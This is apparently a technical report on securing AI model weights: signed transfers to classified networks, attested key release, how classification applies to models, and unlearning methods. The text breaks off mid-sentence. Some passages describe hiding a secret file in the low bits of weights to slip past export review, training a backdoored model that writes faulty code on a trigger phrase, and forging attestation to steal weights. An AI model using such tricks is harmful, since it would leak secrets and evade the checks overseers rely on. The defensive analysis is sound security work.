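Suppose the hospital group's servers pass at 3 p.m. on a Friday. The developer then has strong evidence that, at that moment, the memory it knew about was full of random data, except for the small part that had to stay in use and any spare flash. This evidence doesn't cover backups in another building. If the group had copied the weights there on Thursday, it could load them back onto the same servers within ten minutes of passing.

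## How are weights and data moved between secure environments?

In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, with armed guards and locked metal briefcases. The briefcases contained the weights of OpenAI's o3 model, according to *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an April 2026 Vox article by Joshua Keating, who had visited the laboratory. The weights were for Venado, a supercomputer now used for classified weapons research.

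Accounts disagree about when Venado joined the classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced the coming move on 30 January. *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025), published on 1 May, described the machine's future work "as it moves to a classified network". On 28 August, the laboratory said Venado was running o3 after moving "earlier this year", and ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, dated the move to early 2025. Vox puts it in August and reports that scientists first used the system for a wide range of research. A move that began around May and finished in August would reconcile most of these accounts, but the laboratory does not seem to have published exact dates.

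If Venado was still unclassified in May, OpenAI could in principle have taken the drives back. If it was already classified, the drives presumably became classified when staff connected them, and the rules for classified media would have governed their disposal. Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory seems to have said publicly what kind of media the briefcases held, whether OpenAI had encrypted the weights, or whether anyone wiped, kept or destroyed the media afterwards.

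### A transfer step by step

Suppose a developer sends the 500 GB quantised model from the earlier examples to an agency's secret network. A careful transfer might go as follows:

1. The developer makes an inventory of the files the agency needs and leaves out everything else, such as optimiser state, logs and test scripts. A program computes a hash of each file and writes the file names and hashes into a list called a manifest.
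2. The developer signs the manifest with a private key. The agency already has the matching public key, which it obtained by another route.
3. A program encrypts the files with a random key and writes only the encrypted versions to new drives.
4. The developer sends the encryption key separately, perhaps with a second courier, or locks it so that only a hardware security module at the agency can open it.
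5. A courier carries the drives in sealed cases. Both sides record the serial numbers of the drives and the seals.
6. On an isolated machine, the agency's staff decrypt the files and scan them for malicious code.
7. The staff import the files into the secret network, either through a one-way link or on a drive that stays there.
8. A computer on the secret network hashes every file again, compares the results with the manifest and checks the signature.
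9. The agency signs a receipt that identifies the manifest, the drives and the person who took custody of them.
10. The agency sanitises or destroys the drives under the rules for their classification, and wipes the scanning machine.

Encryption and scanning are the hardest steps to reconcile. Encryption protects the weights if someone steals the case, but a scanner can't inspect encrypted files, so the scanning machine has to hold a readable copy of the whole model. That machine therefore needs the same protection as the server that will run the model, and the agency needs to erase it just as carefully.

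The agency also has to keep the encryption key away from the courier and the drives, because anyone with both a drive and the key can decrypt its contents. Once the agency has imported the weights, both sides can protect the developer by destroying their copies of the key, which leaves the encrypted copy on the drives unreadable. Even then, a drive that staff have connected to a secret machine remains classified as secret.

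### What the signature covers

Hashes alone would not protect the agency from a dishonest courier, who could replace both the files and the list of hashes. But the courier could not sign the new list without the developer's private key.

Several companies have agreed on a common format for signing models, which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a manifest that lists every file in a model with its hash, and one signature that covers the whole list. The signature is in a separate file, so signing does not alter the weights.

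Signing the whole set protects against changes that a check on the weights alone would miss. A model also needs configuration files and a tokeniser, which converts text into the numbers the model works with. If someone swaps the tokeniser, the model can behave quite differently even though every weight is intact. The agency should also reject any file that is not in the manifest, since an attacker might add one.

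The hashes in the manifest for the earlier checkpoint of 2,000 pieces take up only 64 KB, at 32 bytes each. If a drive has damaged one piece, only that piece fails the check, and the developer can resend 7 GB instead of 14 TB. Hashing the agency's 500 GB model to check it takes about four minutes at an assumed 2 GB a second.

The format works with several kinds of key. With Sigstore, a developer can sign using an online identity instead of keeping a long-term private key. This is convenient for public models, but Sigstore's public service records signatures in an open log, which a computer on a secret network can't go online to consult. An agency would more likely use a private Sigstore service or an ordinary key pair. The accompanying software, *model-signing*, also works with hardware devices that hold the signing key.

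Some distributors of public models already use the format. NVIDIA signs each version of the models in its NGC catalogue, and OpenSSF worked with Google's model-sharing site Kaggle on a prototype that signs models when developers upload them.

The timing of the signature also matters. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) recommend signing models during training and checking the signature at every use. They point out that nothing on a public model site shows whether an uploaded model matches what its developers meant to produce. If an attacker alters the weights a week before the developer packs the drives, and the developer signs only when packing them, the altered weights will pass every later signature check.

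A manifest also records exactly which model the agency received, a detail public statements often omit. In January 2025, Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reported that OpenAI would install o1 "or another o-series" model on Venado. In August, Los Alamos named o3, while NNSA (2025), the agency responsible for the weapons laboratories, said only "o-series" in an otherwise nearly identical statement. To find and erase those weights later, someone would need their hashes.

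If the signature is valid and every hash matches, the agency has an intact copy of what the developer signed. The match doesn't show what happened to the original, which in a normal delivery stays with the developer. Likewise, if the hospital group from the earlier example returned the weights on a drive at the end of its licence, matching hashes would show that the group still had a perfect copy on the day it filled the drive, but not that it had since erased the weights from its servers.

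### Bringing files in and taking them out

When an agency imports weights into a secret network, it mainly worries about whether the files are genuine and harmless. Importing unclassified files reveals no secrets as long as nothing travels back. When the agency exports a file, it must decide whether the file contains anything secret, and someone with release authority usually has to approve. An adapter might therefore be imported in an hour but never be approved for export after one training run on secret reports.

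Even small exports need this review. If the model crashes and the developer asks for the error log, the log may contain a user's secret prompt. The receipt for the weights is also information from a secure site, so the agency may prefer to write it by hand before importing the files.

A data diode lets data travel in only one direction. A typical one has a light source on the sending side and a light detector on the receiving side, joined by an optical fibre. The receiving side has no light source, so it can't send anything back, even if an attacker installs software there. A diode that points into a secret network lets weights in without letting secrets leak out over the same link.

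Because a diode carries data only one way, the receiver can't acknowledge anything or ask for a lost piece again. The sender adds redundant data so that the receiver can repair small gaps, and the receiver checks the repairs against the manifest. Speed is rarely a problem. Ignoring the redundant data, a diode that carries 10 gigabits a second would transfer the 500 GB model in under seven minutes and the full 14 TB checkpoint in a little over three hours.

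A cross-domain solution is a controlled connection between networks of different classification. It may contain diodes, but it also includes filters that control which data can pass. For a text document, a filter can check for classification markings and forbidden words, remove hidden comments and macros (small programs inside a document), and rebuild the file in a simpler format. A human reviewer can then read what is left.

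These methods do not work for weights. A filter can check that a file has the right structure, its tables have the expected sizes and every number is valid. It can't determine whether the numbers came from training on public websites or on secret reports, because no particular number corresponds to a sentence or a source. A reviewer would learn nothing by reading them either. Google (2025) makes a similar point about imports, calling models "an uninspectable collection of weights (sometimes also with arbitrary code)" that an attacker can tamper with.

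An insider could also hide a secret file inside weights. A 4 GB adapter contains 2 billion 16-bit numbers. If the insider replaced the last bit of each number with one bit of the file, the adapter would carry 250 MB of hidden data, or about 125,000 pages of plain text at 2,000 characters a page. In the 16-bit format that most AI training uses, changing the last bit alters a number by less than 1%, so the adapter would probably work much as before.

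An export filter could defeat this trick by randomizing the last bit of every number. This would change every hash, so the agency would need to sign a new manifest after filtering. The filter would not remove secrets that the model had learned in training, which are a separate problem for anyone who wants to release it. A data diode pointing out of the secret network does not prevent either kind of leak, because it lets secrets through along with all other data.

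### Files that can run code

Opening some model files can give an attacker control of the computer. Many older model files use pickle, a storage format from Python, the language of most AI software. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the stored data, and the computer carries them out as it loads the file. An attacker can add an instruction that deletes files or installs a program, and the model will still load and answer questions normally.

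Other formats hold only tensors, the tables of numbers that make up a model. A file in safetensors, the best-known of these formats, starts with a short header that lists each tensor's name, size, number type and position, and the rest is raw numbers. The loading software copies these numbers into memory and executes nothing from the file. The format also forbids gaps between tensors, so an importer can account for every byte.

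PyTorch, the most widely used AI training software, now blocks most instructions in pickle files by default. That reduces the danger, but in 2025 its developers fixed a flaw that let a malicious file bypass the restriction. A tensor-only file is safer because it contains no instructions to run, though the software that loads it can still have bugs.

The developer should convert the weights to a tensor-only format before signing them, because if the agency converts them on its scanning machine, the new files won't match the developer's manifest. The agency also has to check the rest of the package. Models with unusual designs often come with Python code needed to run them, and staff have to review that code as they would any other software.

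A safe file format does not make the model safe. Someone could train a model to write faulty code whenever a particular phrase appears in the prompt, and store it in a valid safetensors file. A malware scan would not detect this, and neither would a signature check if the developer had signed the file. The agency would have to test the model's behaviour, and its tests might not include the phrase.

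### Sending weights so that the data can stay put

The three nuclear weapons laboratories have also tried exchanging weights. Each has data that it can't easily share. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025) reports that they built a shared prototype by federated learning, in which each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting weights to a server, which averages them and sends the result back for the next round.

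Carlson (2026), a Sandia researcher, describes encrypted network connections between the laboratories' computers in his slides *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs*. He gives the size of a 70-billion-parameter model as about 130 GB per copy. He labels the weights as 32-bit numbers, but at 4 bytes each they would take 280 GB, so the figure fits 16-bit numbers.

Because the server is at Sandia, each round sends four copies between sites, one each way for Los Alamos and for Livermore. Carlson reports eight rounds for the federated runs, though the run with the 70-billion-parameter model was still in progress. At 140 GB per copy in decimal units, eight rounds would move about 4.5 TB.

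Sending weights over a network avoids the need to carry a drive by courier and destroy it afterwards, but it still leaves copies. Averaging requires several copies of the model at once, and Carlson recommends keeping a persistent record of the training state so that a failed run can restart. He also lists passing weights through files as an improvement that would save memory. Unless the software reliably deletes those files, each site may accumulate weights from every round.

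In every round, weights trained on one laboratory's data leave that laboratory. A memorandum of understanding between the three laboratories covers data management and what Sandia's programme director Jen Gaudioso calls "weight-transfer protocols". Sandia Lab News does not describe those protocols, but it reports that researchers are still working to ensure that the model will not memorise or reproduce the shared data. Transferring the weights may therefore also transfer some of the data.

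NNSA wants to use the technique with classified datasets. Carlson's published training times come from a test on scientific papers that the team had divided among the three laboratories.

### Releasing the key only to approved hardware

With attestation, a developer can let a customer run a model without giving it readable weights. In the hospital example, the release of the key might work like this:

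1. The hospital group stores the encrypted weights on its server and starts a protected virtual machine, whose memory the group's own administrators can't read. It runs software that the developer has approved.
2. The virtual machine creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. The private key never leaves its protected memory.
3. The developer's key server sends a random number, so that the group can't reuse an old report.
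4. The server's processor signs a report that includes hashes of the software, the random number and the new public key. The accelerator signs a report about its own firmware and settings.
5. The key server checks both signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and compares the hashes with its list of approved versions.
6. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the weights' key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it.
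7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, loads the model and returns only its answers.

If an employee of the hospital group copies the files to another computer, they get 500 GB of encrypted data they can't read. When the licence ends, the developer sets its key server to refuse further requests, and the model won't start again. This protects the developer much better than relying on the group to wipe its drives, because it also covers encrypted copies in forgotten backups.

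A machine that already has the key can keep running the model until it restarts or loses power, perhaps for months, even if the developer refuses further requests. The developer can shorten this period by having the approved software request permission every hour and erase the key if the developer refuses. The software then needs a reliable clock, because the hospital group controls the server's clock and could set it back.

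The approved software also has to be trustworthy. If it has a debugging command that writes the model's memory to a file, the weights can leak even though the attestation report is genuine. The hospital group will want to inspect it too, because it is putting patient records into a sealed machine running software that the developer chose.

An air gap makes the arrangement harder, because a server on a secret network can't contact a developer's key server on the internet. The agency could run the key server inside the secret network, but the developer would then depend on the agency to withdraw the key. The developer's cleared staff could run the key server there instead.

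OpenAI keeps control in a different way under its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon. It provides its models for classified work only through the cloud, manages the safety software itself and keeps cleared employees involved, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* (2026). The weights presumably stay with OpenAI or its cloud provider, so the Pentagon would have no copy to return. But the Pentagon then needs the supplier every time it uses the model, whereas Los Alamos is less dependent because it has the weights on its own supercomputer.

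### How attested release can fail

The developer has to trust the chip makers completely. A processor's attestation is convincing only because the manufacturer certified the key that signed it. A manufacturer that misused or lost control of its certificates could make any machine look genuine. Outsiders can't fully check the design, because firmware such as NVIDIA's is closed-source.

Physical attacks are a more immediate concern, because the hospital group has the server in its own building. In autumn 2025, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham announced Battering RAM, an attack on the memory protection of Intel and AMD server processors. It uses a $50 device, placed between the processor and the memory, to redirect requests to the wrong memory locations. It works on DDR4, an older type of memory.

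TEE.fail, which researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published in October 2025, extended this kind of attack to DDR5, the type of memory in current servers. Their equipment cost less than $1,000. It recorded the encrypted traffic between processor and memory, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. The researchers used these repetitions to recover the secret keys that Intel processors use in attestation. They could then forge attestation reports that passed the normal checks.

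With a forged report, the hospital group could run the approved software on an unprotected machine, receive the weights' key and copy the decrypted model. A genuine report from the accelerator would not prevent this, because the weights pass through the host before reaching the accelerator. The researchers showed that their attack therefore also undermines NVIDIA's confidential mode.

Intel and AMD said in response to both attacks that their products are not designed to stop someone with physical access to the memory. That is a reasonable limit if the server is in a guarded data centre and the developer trusts the guards. In the hospital's case, the developer doesn't trust the company that guards the server. The developer could send its own staff to install and seal the server and record its processor's identity, and then refuse keys to any other machine. An attacker would then have to break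 the seals without anyone noticing, which is harder than buying a spare server and working on it in private.

Attested release is therefore useful against careless employees, stolen drives and administrators who have only remote access. It is much weaker against an organisation willing to take its own server apart, and the weights of a frontier model would justify spending far more than $1,000 on equipment.

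Withdrawing a key also can't undo an earlier theft. Suppose the group extracts the weights' key in March and the developer cuts off access in June. The stolen key can still decrypt any copy of the encrypted files, including one on an old backup tape. The developer can encrypt its next model with a new key, but it can't re-encrypt files that someone else already has.

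## Can a model trained on classified data be cleaned and released?

Nobody has shown a reliable way to remove classified information from a large model that has learned it. An agency that wants to release a model is better off releasing weights never trained on classified data, such as a checkpoint saved before the classified training or the original model without its classified adapter. But then the recipient gets nothing the model learned from the classified documents, which is often what made it worth sharing. The US government doesn't seem to have published a rule on how to classify a model trained on classified data.

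### What the weights keep

A model has memorised a training example if its weights retain the example and someone can recover it from the model. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) measured memorisation by giving a model the first half of each 100-token passage (tokens are words or parts of words) and calculating the probability that it would produce the second half exactly. By one of their measures, a model has memorised a passage if that probability is above 50%. To reach 50%, the model has to give each of the 50 tokens in the second half a probability of about 98.6% on average, since 0.986^50 ≈ 0.5.

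By that measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book, but the models they tested had not memorised most books. Repetition probably explains much of the difference, because text from a famous book appears all over the internet. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2022), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found that removing duplicates from the training data made models produce memorised text ten times less often.

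Fine-tuning on a small set of documents reintroduces repetition. An agency that trains a model on 1,000 secret reports in five passes exposes it to each report five times, and to standard paragraphs that analysts copy between reports far more often. The fine-tuning method also affects how much a model leaks. *An Empirical Analysis of Memorization in Fine-tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues, 2022) found that models leaked most when only their final layer was trained, and less when they were fine-tuned with small adapters.

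An adapter has plenty of room for secrets, however. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. They estimated that the models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the 4 GB adapter from the earlier examples, with its 2 billion parameters, could hold

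2 billion × 3.6 bits = 7.2 billion bits, or 900 MB.

Ten thousand five-page reports come to only about 100 MB of plain text. The estimate is rough, because the team measured whole models rather than adapters, and a model that is also learning general patterns memorises less.

Tests for exact wording also miss paraphrased leaks. A model that gives the location of a secret radar station has disclosed it, whether or not the output quotes the report.

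### How the classification rules would apply

US classification rules treat a paraphrase like a quotation. In an example from ClearanceJobs, a careers site for people with security clearances, an employee paraphrases secret charts for a presentation, and the presentation is secret even if it contains none of the charts. This is derivative classification, in which staff carry over a decision that an authorised official (an original classification authority) has already made about the information.

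If a fine-tuned model answers a question with a fact from a secret report, the answer is secret, and presumably so are the weights that produced it. The weights are harder to classify if nobody has got the model to reveal anything secret. They could be like the judgement an analyst develops by reading secret reports for years, which an agency can't mark as secret or lock in a safe, or like a coded copy of the reports that nobody has yet worked out how to read. Treating them as a coded copy is safer, given how much models can memorise.

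Giving the weights the highest classification of anything in the training data is simple to administer, but one top secret memo among a million ordinary documents would make the whole model top secret.

Weights might also be classified even if none of the training documents were. *Classified National Security Information* (eCFR, 2010), a federal regulation, covers classification by compilation, in which unclassified facts become classified when combined. Staff apply existing guidance if it covers the combination. If the combination reveals something new that meets the criteria for classification, they have to refer it to an original classification authority.

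Suppose a navy trains a model on unclassified fuel orders, crew rosters and dockyard schedules, and the model learns to predict when submarines will leave port. The navy would probably want to classify the model, even though nobody wrote the departure dates down. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, raises a similar concern in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026), pointing out that an adversary can infer sensitive information from separately declassified pieces. A model could make those inferences for anyone who can query it.

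The navy could settle the question before training by adding an entry to its classification guide, which tells staff how to classify a programme's information. The entry could classify weights trained on fuel orders alone as unclassified and weights trained on all three sources as secret. The regulation requires each guide to state precisely which elements need protection and at what level. The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) is the manual for writing these guides. Agencies have to review their guidance at least every five years, which is slow for models that a team may retrain every month.

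The opposite mistake, releasing a model that should have stayed classified, is hard to correct. Under the regulation, information declassified without proper authority remains classified, and the agency has to restore its markings. Restoring them would do little to protect the information in a model that a partner has already downloaded.

### What the government has published

The Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the classification system, issued guidance on AI in March 2026. The guidance prohibits agency staff from entering classified information into an AI system connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to any environment not accredited for such information (ISOO, 2026). It contains no rule on how to classify a model trained on classified information in an accredited system.

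The guidance distinguishes "closed" systems, which stay the same after deployment unless their developers change them, from "open" ones, which may update their internal parameters as they receive new information. An agency can classify a closed model once, but an open model on a secret network could learn new information after it is classified, so a decision made at deployment may soon be out of date.

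The closest public rule concerns privacy. In November 2024, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued interim guidance on AI for the US intelligence agencies, which already follow rules approved by the Attorney General on handling information about Americans. According to *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026), an agency that fine-tunes a model on such information must follow the existing rules on "use, querying, retention, and dissemination".

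Feldman argues that these rules make no sense for weights, because an agency can't look up or delete one person's record in a trained model. A cautious agency might therefore stop adapting models itself and instead buy commercial ones it can't inspect. Feldman wants exemptions for models with verifiable privacy protections, and rules that distinguish storing information from learning from it.

The practical complaint is fair, but the distinction is less clear than Feldman suggests. Feldman acknowledges that models sometimes reproduce training passages, but considers the risk increasingly manageable with safeguards such as output filters, audit logs and testing. Filters and logs work only while the agency runs the model, because anyone who receives the weights can run them without either.

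ODNI's guidance also contains a test that could apply to memorisation. According to the summary *Interim Guidance on Foundation AI models issued by the Intelligence Community*, whether acquiring a model counts as collecting its training data depends partly on whether the agency can access the data in its initial form. If a model reproduces part of a document word for word, the user can access that part in its initial form.

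A clear rule may soon be more urgent. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, citing MIT Technology Review, described plans to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train models on surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. Before training began in accredited data centres, the Pentagon would test how well the models performed with unclassified data such as commercial satellite images. Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* adds that the Pentagon would train copies of the companies' models.

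The Pentagon would still own the data, but that wouldn't determine who may keep the weights. Using separate copies would at least leave the companies' commercial models unchanged, as long as nothing learned from the military copies was transferred to them.

A model could also leak classified information without being released. Aalok Mehta, director of the Wadhwani AI Center, has warned that a model might reveal an agent's name to military users who lack the clearance to know it, according to a Greek news report, myportal.gr's *Πεντάγωνο*.

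### Ways to avoid or remove the secrets

Suppose an agency has trained a model on both unclassified manuals and secret reports, and wants to give an unclassified partner as much of the model as possible. Some of its options are available only if it planned for them before training.

| Option | What the partner gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | The model as it was before the secret training | None of the later training, even the unclassified part |
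| Retraining without the reports | A model trained on all the unclassified data | Cost, and secret documents that someone has mislabelled |
| Training in separable parts (SISA) | The parts that never learned from the reports | Large storage needs, and parts trained on less data |
| Detachable adapter | The original model, perhaps with an unclassified adapter | None of what the secret adapter learned |
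| Differential privacy | A model on which each record had only a limited effect | Little protection for facts that appear in many records |
| Certified removal | A model provably close to a retrained one | Proofs that mostly cover simple models |
| Approximate unlearning | Most of the model's abilities | Secrets that may still be in the weights |

**Retraining** without the classified data is the standard against which researchers judge the other methods. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text related to biological weapons. The models resisted learning the subject even when later trained on up to 300 million tokens of such text. But they could use the information when someone included it in a prompt, so an agency would have to withhold the retrieval index as well as the reports.

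Filtering requires the agency to know which documents are secret. Lawrence reports that an Air Force notice from August 2026 cited high error rates and frequent over-classification in the Pentagon's current process. The Pentagon now plans to try an AI-aided system for classification decisions, which may help but could also spread mistakes faster. A filter that relies on markings would miss a secret report marked unclassified, or a summary that an engineer made for training and forgot to mark.

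**SISA** (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training reduces the computation needed for retraining. *Proof of Unlearning* (Weng, Yao and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. The developer divides the data into shards and trains a separate model on each, adding the data one slice at a time and saving the model after every slice. To answer a question, the software combines the predictions of all the models. To remove a document, the developer goes back to the version saved before adding the slice that contains it and repeats the training from there without the document.

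If the agency puts all the secret reports in the last slice of each shard, it can release the model versions saved just before training on those slices, without retraining anything. If it later finds a secret report in the third slice of one shard, it has to retrain on that shard from the third slice onwards. Weng and colleagues cite speed-ups of 2.45 to 4.63 times over retraining from scratch. If these applied to a model that cost $78 million to train, as GPT-4 reportedly did, removal would cost $17 million to $32 million. But the figures come from much smaller models that classified shopping records and photographs of house numbers.

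SISA is also awkward for a large language model. Ten shards with ten slices each would produce 100 saved models. For the trillion-parameter model, at 2 TB per copy, the weights alone would take up 200 TB, and every copy that had learned from secret data would have to be tracked and eventually erased. Running ten models to answer each question would also take much more computing power than running one.

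**A detachable adapter** is usually more practical. The original weights never change, so the agency can remove the adapter and return to exactly the model it started with. The partner can check this without trusting the agency. If the hash of the weights matches the developer's signed manifest, the secret reports have not affected them.

The agency could also train one adapter on the unclassified manuals and another on the secret reports, and give the partner only the first. It would have to train the unclassified adapter on the original model, because training it with the secret adapter attached could let secret information influence it. Merging an adapter into the main weights would change their hash and make the adapter much harder to separate from them.

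Separate adapters would help with Mehta's concern too, since the agency could load only the adapters each user is cleared for. They also partly answer Feldman's objection about deleting records. When the agency has to delete some records, it can destroy the adapter trained on them and train a new one on the remaining records.

### Limiting what any one record can teach

Differential privacy limits how much the trained model can depend on any single record. The usual training method caps how far each record can move the weights, then adds random noise to the combined update. The definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. If M is the training process and S is any set of models it might produce, then

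Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. Delta (δ) is a tiny amount by which the probability may exceed that limit. The bound holds for every set S, including the set of models that would reveal a particular secret under a particular attack.

Google's VaultGemma, released in 2025, is a language model with 1 billion parameters whose developers used this method from the start. They report an ε of 2 and a δ of about 10^−10, where a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Suppose one such sequence contains a secret six-digit code. With a model that had never seen the code, an attacker would guess it with a probability of one in a million. With the trained model, the probability is at most

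e² × 1/1,000,000 + 10^−10 ≈ 7.4 in a million.

The guarantee quickly fails when the code appears in several records, because the ε values add up. For ten records, the factor is e^20, or about 485 million. Multiplying one in a million by that factor gives an upper bound of about 485. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, this bound no longer limits the chance that the model reveals the code, although the model still might not reveal it.

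Differential privacy protects details that are particular to one record. It works well for hospital data because the useful patterns appear across many patients, while the private details are specific to each. It is much less suited to classified data, because a weapons programme's central secret may appear in every report. An agency could treat the whole programme as a single record, but it would have to add so much noise that the model would learn almost nothing from the reports.

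Differential privacy also reduces a model's quality. Google said VaultGemma performs comparably to ordinary models from about five years earlier. Fine-tuning an existing model with differential privacy is less demanding because the model has already learned language from public text.

Certified removal gives a similar guarantee for a record removed after training. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues defined it in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2020). For any set of possible models, the probability that the cleaned model is in the set must be within a factor of e^ε of the probability that a model retrained without the record is in it. Their method estimates how the record changed the weights, reverses the estimated change and relies on noise added during training to hide the remaining error.

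That error has a proven limit for simple models such as logistic regression, whose training has one best solution. Training a large language model has no single best solution. An agency could still use the method on the last layer of an image classifier if all the earlier layers had learned only from public photographs. To use it on a language model trained on secret reports, the agency would need a proof that nobody yet has.

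### Approximate unlearning

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Retraining and SISA do this exactly, while approximate methods are faster but leave some error. Amnesiac unlearning, an approximate method, records the changes each document makes to the weights during training and later subtracts them.

A model with a single weight shows what can go wrong. The weight starts at 0, and each training example is a number that moves the weight halfway towards it. The agency trains first on a secret 8, which moves the weight from 0 to 4, and then on a public 2, which moves it from 4 to 3. Amnesiac unlearning subtracts the secret's update of 4, which leaves

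3 − 4 = −1.

If the agency had trained only on the public example, 2, the weight would have gone from 0 to 1. The subtraction doesn't give 1 because the secret example also affected the later update, making the public example lower the weight by 1 instead of raising it by 1. Someone who knew the public example and the method could even work back from −1 to the secret example, 8.

Another method runs training in reverse on the secret documents, so that the model gets worse at predicting them. Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, call this optimisation-based unlearning. It needs no record of the original updates, so an agency can use it on an existing model. But experiments suggest that a model's weights often still hold the information in a passage after the model has become worse at producing it.

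### Whether unlearned material comes back

Compression alone can undo much of the effect of unlearning. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested methods designed to remove information without damaging the model's other abilities. At full precision, the unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the information targeted for removal. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised that to 83%.

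The likely reason is that these methods change the weights only slightly. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54. If the compressed model can store only multiples of 0.1, both values round to 0.5 and the change disappears. An agency that tests a model at full precision and then releases the 4-bit version to save space may therefore release secrets that its tests didn't find.

Further training can restore the information too. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that as few as 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo leading unlearning methods. The tests involved hazardous knowledge from the models' original training, not secret documents.

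Retraining can restore a model's knowledge of unlearned facts even when those facts are not in the new training data. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) used unlearning on a collection of facts, retrained the model on some of them and tested it on the others, which it could not have learned or guessed from the retraining data. The model regained 88% of its original accuracy, so much of the information must have survived in the weights.

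Deeb and Roger's results also suggest that information from a later round of fine-tuning may be easier to remove than information from the original training. Secret reports would normally be added through fine-tuning, so an agency might do better than the 88% figure implies. The agency would still need to test its own model, both after compression and after further training.

A more promising approach is to unlearn first and then train a fresh or partly randomised model to imitate the result. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on simple language and arithmetic tasks, this matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the compute. The new model learns to copy the unlearned model's outputs and acquires much less of the knowledge that remains in that model but doesn't show in its outputs. This may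 be the best option for an agency that has lost its earlier checkpoints, though many agencies would prefer to retrain because the method still needs most of the compute that retraining does.

### What inspecting the weights can settle

Prompting a model can reveal secrets but cannot prove that it contains none. If 1,000 randomly chosen prompts produce no secrets, the inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such prompts would produce one, by the same arithmetic as for reading back a wiped drive. A public service that answered a million similar prompts a day could still disclose secrets up to about 3,000 times daily. Someone looking for secrets would also choose prompts more likely to reveal them than random ones.

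Comparing the weights before and after unlearning doesn't solve the problem, as Thudi, Jia and colleagues argued in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2022). Training software usually averages the updates from a batch of examples, and different batches can have the same average. In the one-weight model, a batch with the secret 8 and a public 2 averages 5, as does a batch with a public 4 and a public 6. Both move the weight from 0 to 2.5, so an inspector who sees 2.5 can't tell which batch the agency used.

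Thudi and colleagues showed that something similar is approximately true of neural networks. For a training run that included a particular example, they could find other batches that left it out and produced nearly the same weights. A dishonest agency could therefore present a false training log, or leave the weights unchanged and claim that it had already unlearned the example. Thudi and colleagues concluded that "unlearned" describes the process that produced the weights, so an auditor has to check that process.

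Later work limits this argument. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta, Nikolić and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which no other batch produces exactly the same result, and the checkpoints tested met them. An auditor who demanded an exact match could then catch a false log. However, the same training run can give slightly different numbers on different chips, so an auditor may have to accept small differences, and a forger can try to stay within them.

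The argument also matters less to an official deciding on release than to a person who wants their data removed. The official needs to know what the weights reveal. If they reveal the location of a secret radar station, they are unsafe to release, even with a convincing log that omits the report.

### Proving that the agency did the unlearning

Eisenhofer and colleagues respond to this problem by having the model's owner prove every step of training and unlearning. Suppose an ally lent the agency some secret reports and has now withdrawn permission to use them. With their protocol, the agency would proceed as follows:

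1. It gives every training record an identifier and commits to the whole dataset using hashes, so that it can't quietly swap records later.
2. It trains the model and produces a proof that the agreed training program, run on that dataset, gave those weights.
3. When the ally asks for a report's removal, the agency runs the agreed unlearning program and proves that it did so correctly.
4. It also proves that the report is absent from the new dataset, and a chain of hashes prevents it from adding the same record back in a later update.

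The proofs are SNARKs, short cryptographic proofs that the ally can check without repeating the computation. The agency can keep its other training records private, which would be essential if they came from other allies.

Eisenhofer and colleagues implemented the protocol for retraining, amnesiac unlearning and optimisation-based unlearning. They used linear regression, logistic regression and simple neural networks on tasks with two possible answers. They report that verifying the training takes most of the computation and that verifying the unlearning adds little.

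A later system gives an idea of the cost for a larger model. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. The ally could check the proof in a fraction of a second. The trillion-parameter model is 100,000 times larger. If the time grew in proportion, proving a single step would take

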